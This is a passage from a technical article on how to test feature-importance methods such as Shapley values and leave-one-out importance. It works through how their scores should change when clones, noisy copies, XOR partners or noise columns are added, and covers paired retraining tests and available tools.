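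Their own score has the opposite problem. Like leave-one-out importance, it is zero for a feature with an exact copy among its related features, so the original's score should fall to nearly zero as the copies become closer to exact. They acknowledge that the score can't distinguish an original from an identical copy unless someone designates the original or a rule breaks the tie.

### Populations with known answers

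A better test starts from populations small enough to calculate v(S) for every set. Two kinds are enough for most purposes. With ten binary features there are 1,024 sets and 1,024 combinations of values, so a computer can list them all. With normally distributed features and a linear target, R-squared has a formula:

v(S) = cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c / Var(Y)

Here c is the vector of covariances between the features in S and the target, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those features. The binary populations can include XOR, and the normal ones can include suppressors and exact or noisy copies of other features.

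The tester then adds five kinds of feature, one at a time, always starting from the same dataset:

- a column of random noise, which should change nothing
- a clone of one old feature
- noisy copies of that feature, from poor to nearly perfect
- an XOR partner for a feature that looks useless alone
- a suppressor.

The dataset should have at least two existing features, because cloning one input of an XOR lowers that input's Shapley value and raises the other's. A test that tracks only the cloned feature would miss the predicted increase in the other.

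For the noisy copies, the paper by Sengupta and colleagues on explanation reliability offers a convenient recipe:

copy = α × original + √(1 − α²) × noise

If the original and the noise are independent and each has variance 1, the copy also has variance 1, and its correlation with the original is α. If the original completely determines the target, then v(original) = 1, v(copy) = α², and v(original, copy) = 1. With the copy included, the original's leave-one-out importance is 1 − α² and its Shapley value is 1 − α²/2.

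| α | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Univariate and MCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The test needs both exact clones and near-copies because some methods handle one well and the other badly. Permutation importance of a linear regression is an example. As long as α is below 1, the regression gives the original a coefficient of 1 and the copy a coefficient of 0, so the original's permutation importance stays at 2. At α = 1, the data no longer determine the coefficients, and the score can take almost any value. The score would therefore look erratic if tested only with exact clones, and unaffected by redundancy if tested only with near-copies.

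### The predicted changes

Before running any software, the tester should write down the expected score of every old feature with and without each new feature. The table lists these scores for the earlier examples, where MCI is a feature's largest marginal contribution to any set of features. The value function is R-squared, except for the product Z × W, where it is the share of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

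| Added feature | Old feature | Univariate | Leave-one-out | Shapley | MCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, added to the XOR flips | Either flip | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| Clone of a coin flip that equals the target | The original | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| Clone of one XOR flip | The copied flip | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.17 | 1 → 1 |
| Clone of one XOR flip | The other flip | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.67 | 1 → 1 |
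| Second blood pressure reading | First reading | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.17 | 0.5 → 0.33 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Proxy for Z, when the target is Z × W | Z | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.19 | 0.5 → 0.23 | 1 → 1 |
| Proxy for Z, when the target is Z × W | W | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.64 | 1 → 1 |
| The second XOR flip | The first flip | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 1 |
| Recording of the hum | First microphone | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 1 |
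| Recording of the hum with noise of its own | First microphone | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.67 | 0.5 → 0.58 | 0.5 → 0.67 |

No single row distinguishes all four scores. Adding a clone of the coin flip changes neither univariate importance nor MCI, and adding an XOR partner raises leave-one-out importance and MCI by the same amount. The two rows together do distinguish all four. The clone and the XOR partner change univariate importance by 0 and 0, respectively, leave-one-out importance by −1 and +1, Shapley values by −0.5 and +0.5, and MCI by 0 and +1. When a software package's documentation is vague, this pattern of changes shows which of the four definitions, if any, the software uses.

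The table can also reveal when a score should have changed but didn't. Suppose a program is meant to compute Shapley values, and after one XOR flip is cloned, it lowers the copied flip's score from 0.5 to 0.17 but leaves the other's at 0.5. The survey's tests of movement wouldn't flag an error, because one score fell and adding the clone didn't raise the original's score. But the predicted score for the other flip is 0.67, so the program's score is 0.17 too low.

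### Comparisons that isolate the new feature

Adding a column to a model changes several things at once. The developer retrains the model, which introduces randomness. The algorithm has one more column to choose from, and that column may carry information about the target or the other features. Only this information is relevant to the value function, so the tester needs comparisons that hold the randomness and the number of columns constant.

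Retraining the model with new random seeds, without adding a feature, shows how much the scores vary by chance. In the survey's random-forest example, this test alone would have shown that the method's scores can change by 0.7 by chance.

Adding a shuffled copy of the new column shows the effect of simply having another column. Shuffling keeps the column's values, including the number of distinct ones, but breaks their relation to the target and the other features. Even a worthless column can change the importance of other features. If a forest considers three randomly chosen columns at each split, a given feature is available at 1/3 of the splits when there are nine columns and at 3/10 when there are ten. The forest can also split on a column by chance if it has many distinct values, as happened with the random numbers in the rental data.

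The tester then subtracts the scores obtained with the shuffled column from those obtained with the real one. The differences should match the table. If adding the shuffled column alone changes the existing features' scores, that is evidence of an unjustified change, regardless of how the real column affects them.

The tester should also record how well each model predicts. If a model trained on both XOR flips is right only half the time, as AdaBoost presumably was, its scores can't be used to judge the attribution method. The tester should then switch to a model that can learn the target, or calculate the predictions directly from the population.

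### Measuring the difference

Each repetition should train one model with the new column and one without it on the same rows, then score both on the same test cases. Taking the difference within each pair removes the variation caused by the choice of rows. Reusing the random seed helps less than one might expect, because an extra column can change the algorithm's later random choices.

With M pairs, the mean difference has a 95% interval of about

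mean ± t × s/√M

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and t is close to 2 unless M is small. If s is 0.1, then 25 pairs give an interval of ±0.04. That is enough to confirm the rise of 0.08 in the first microphone's Shapley value when the noisy hum recording joins. Five pairs would give ±0.12, which is not.

If the predicted change is zero, an interval that includes zero isn't enough, since a very noisy method would always pass. The whole interval should lie within a tolerance chosen in advance. A relative tolerance, such as 2% of the full set's value, works for scores in any unit. The survey's fixed tolerance of 0.01 is loose for scores between 0 and 1 and far too strict for scores in the tens.

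A test with ten additions and four old features produces 40 intervals. At the 95% level, even a perfect method will miss about two of them, so a single miss is a reason to repeat that comparison with new data.

A test should report both raw scores and shares, because a feature's share can change when its raw score does not. For example, when the target is the XOR of two coin flips and one flip is cloned, the other flip's leave-one-out score stays at 1. Its share of the total rises from 50% to 100%, because the cloned flip and its copy both score zero. Under MCI, the other flip's score also stays at 1, but its share falls from 50% to 33%.

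### The exact score and its estimate

A wrong change can come from the definition of a score, from the program that computes it, or from estimating it with limited data. Testing all three together makes it hard to know which to fix. The tester should first give the program the exact values v(S) or, if it doesn't accept them, a dataset like those in the survey, with every combination in its exact proportion. The changes should then equal the predictions, apart from rounding. If they don't, the program isn't computing the score it is supposed to compute.

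The next stage uses random samples of increasing size. Consider again the coin flip joined by five columns of random digits. Its Shapley value should stay at 1, and with more data the earlier estimate of 0.55 approaches that value:

| Rows | Estimated importance of the coin flip |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 |

The error shrinks as the number of rows grows, so the definition is sound and the estimator needs either more data or a better way to predict from sets of columns. An error that stayed the same at every sample size would suggest that the estimator itself is at fault. If the average is right but single runs vary widely, averaging over more runs fixes the problem.

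When a method approximates Shapley values from a sample of feature orders, sampling error can also change the scores. To rule this out, the tester can keep each model fixed and increase the number of orders until its scores settle. Any difference that remains between the scores with and without the added feature does not come from sampling error.

### Tools available in 2026

Several tools cover parts of this procedure, including xplainfi, an R package documented in mlr-org's *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations* (2026). It offers leave-one-out, permutation and Shapley-based scores through one interface, and it generates test data, including correlated features, a near-perfect copy, a pure interaction and independent features. In one simulation, a hidden variable influences both a feature and the target. Users can make that variable available as a feature and compare the importance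 scores before and after. None of the simulations focuses on a suppressor, so users have to add that case themselves.

The manual describes the expected results only in words, so the user also has to work out the numbers. In its simulation of correlated features, the target is 2X₁ + X₃ plus a little noise, and X₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁ but no effect of its own. X₁ alone explains a variance of 4, and X₂ alone explains 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. Adding X₂ should therefore lower the Shapley value of X₁ from 4 to 2.38, give X₂ a value of 1.62, and leave X₃ at 1. The manual says that marginal methods will "falsely assign importance" to X₂, but a positive value is correct for a score based on the best predictor that can be built from each set of features.

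mlr-org also warn that the standard errors of the package's Shapley-based scores reflect only the random choice of orders for one trained model. They don't cover retraining, so they can't replace the repeated pairs described above.

For retraining, Caraker and colleagues provide a test that needs at least five models. For each pair of features, it divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error:

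Z = |mean difference| / (s/√M)

The order of the two features is considered unstable if Z is below 1.96. The same formula can compare one feature's importance before and after an addition, using the paired before-and-after differences instead of the differences between features. With only five models, 1.96 is too lenient. The usual threshold is 2.78 for five models and 2.06 for 25. The test also can't distinguish a true tie from a small difference that needs more models to detect. The two tumour measurements differed by about 0.15 standard deviations on average, so 25 models give a Z of only about 0.75, and it would take about 170 to reach 1.96.

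Caraker and colleagues also offer a quick check for unstable pairs that uses a single tree-based model. In breast cancer data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable. The check can therefore help decide which pairs to test by retraining, but its precision on one dataset doesn't show how many unstable pairs it misses.

The reliability index of Sengupta and colleagues turns the size of a change into a number between 0 and 1:

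reliability = 1 / (1 + average change in the scores)

If a method splits credit equally between a coin flip and its clone, the coin flip's score changes by 0.5 with the clone's own score deleted, as before, so the reliability is 0.67. A univariate score doesn't change, so its reliability is 1. A program that gives every feature zero also has a reliability of 1. In the paper's experiments, mutual information and a similar measure of each feature's own association with the output were among the most reliable methods. The index measures stability accurately enough, but it has the same weakness as the survey's ranking, because methods rate higher when their scores don't respond to the added feature. Replacing the change in the scores with its difference from the predicted change would solve this wherever a prediction exists.

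*XAI-Units* (2025) can be used to test attribution scores for single predictions. It provides pairs of datasets and models whose correct attributions follow from the model's formula and a baseline input. The models come ready-made, so training can't affect the result. The number of inputs is adjustable, so a tester could repeat a test with one more input and compare the original inputs' scores. However, the correct attributions depend on the baseline, so a method that defines missing features differently may fail the test without being wrong.

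Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use local scores. It is based on five choices that determine what a score means: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the case, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network. Most methods involve only some of these choices. For a claim about an added feature, readers also need the full list of features before and after, whether the developer retrained the model, how many training runs the scores were averaged over, and the total of the raw scores.

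### Real data

With real data v(S) is unknown, so most of the table has no equivalent. Some predictions don't depend on v(S), though, and these carry over directly:

- Reordering the columns should change nothing.
- A constant column, or a shuffled one, should change nothing beyond chance.
- An exact clone should get the same Shapley value as its original and leave the total unchanged.
- If the model stays fixed and the value function is marginal, a column that the model doesn't use should change nothing, even if it is a clone.

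The survey shows that the simplest of these is worth running, since 288 methods failed the one about order.

The same approach works for language models. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) tests a Shapley-based method, FeatureSHAP, by adding parts to the input that should not contribute to the output and should therefore receive little credit. Some are random noise, and others resemble genuine parts of the input. The realistic insertions are the harder test, but text that a researcher considers irrelevant may still influence the model, in which case a high score is correct. Researchers therefore need to check whether removing the inserted part changes the output, both with and without the other parts present. Comparing the original parts' scores before and after the insertion would also test for unjustified changes.

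A compromise is to use real features with a simulated target, as Chen and colleagues did with the leukaemia genes. If the simulated target is linear in the features, the tester can treat the measured rows as the whole population and use the covariance formula to calculate the R-squared of the best linear prediction from any set of features. The features then keep their real correlations, and the correct scores are known. However, the real target may depend on interactions that the simulation leaves out.

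Leave-one-out importance is the easiest score to check with a real new feature j and the real target. Adding j changes feature i's score by a single pairwise term, the one for the set of all other features. Estimating that term takes four models, which all include the other features and add both i and j, only i, only j, or neither. Training each model several times and measuring its performance on new cases gives an interval for the expected change. Software that approximates leave-one-out importance without retraining can be checked against this interval.

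Checking a change in a Shapley value takes far more training. With 20 old features, the change in one score depends on 524,288 pairwise terms, and estimating even a sample of them means training models on many different feature sets. The change formula gives two rules that take less training to check. First, the combined change in the old scores should equal the new feature's leave-one-out importance minus its Shapley value, which can be checked with only the two full models and the reported scores. Second, no single score should change by more than 1/2. A program can satisfy both rules and still divide the credit wrongly among the old features, so explaining an unexpected fall in one feature's score may still require training the models to see whether the new feature makes it redundant.
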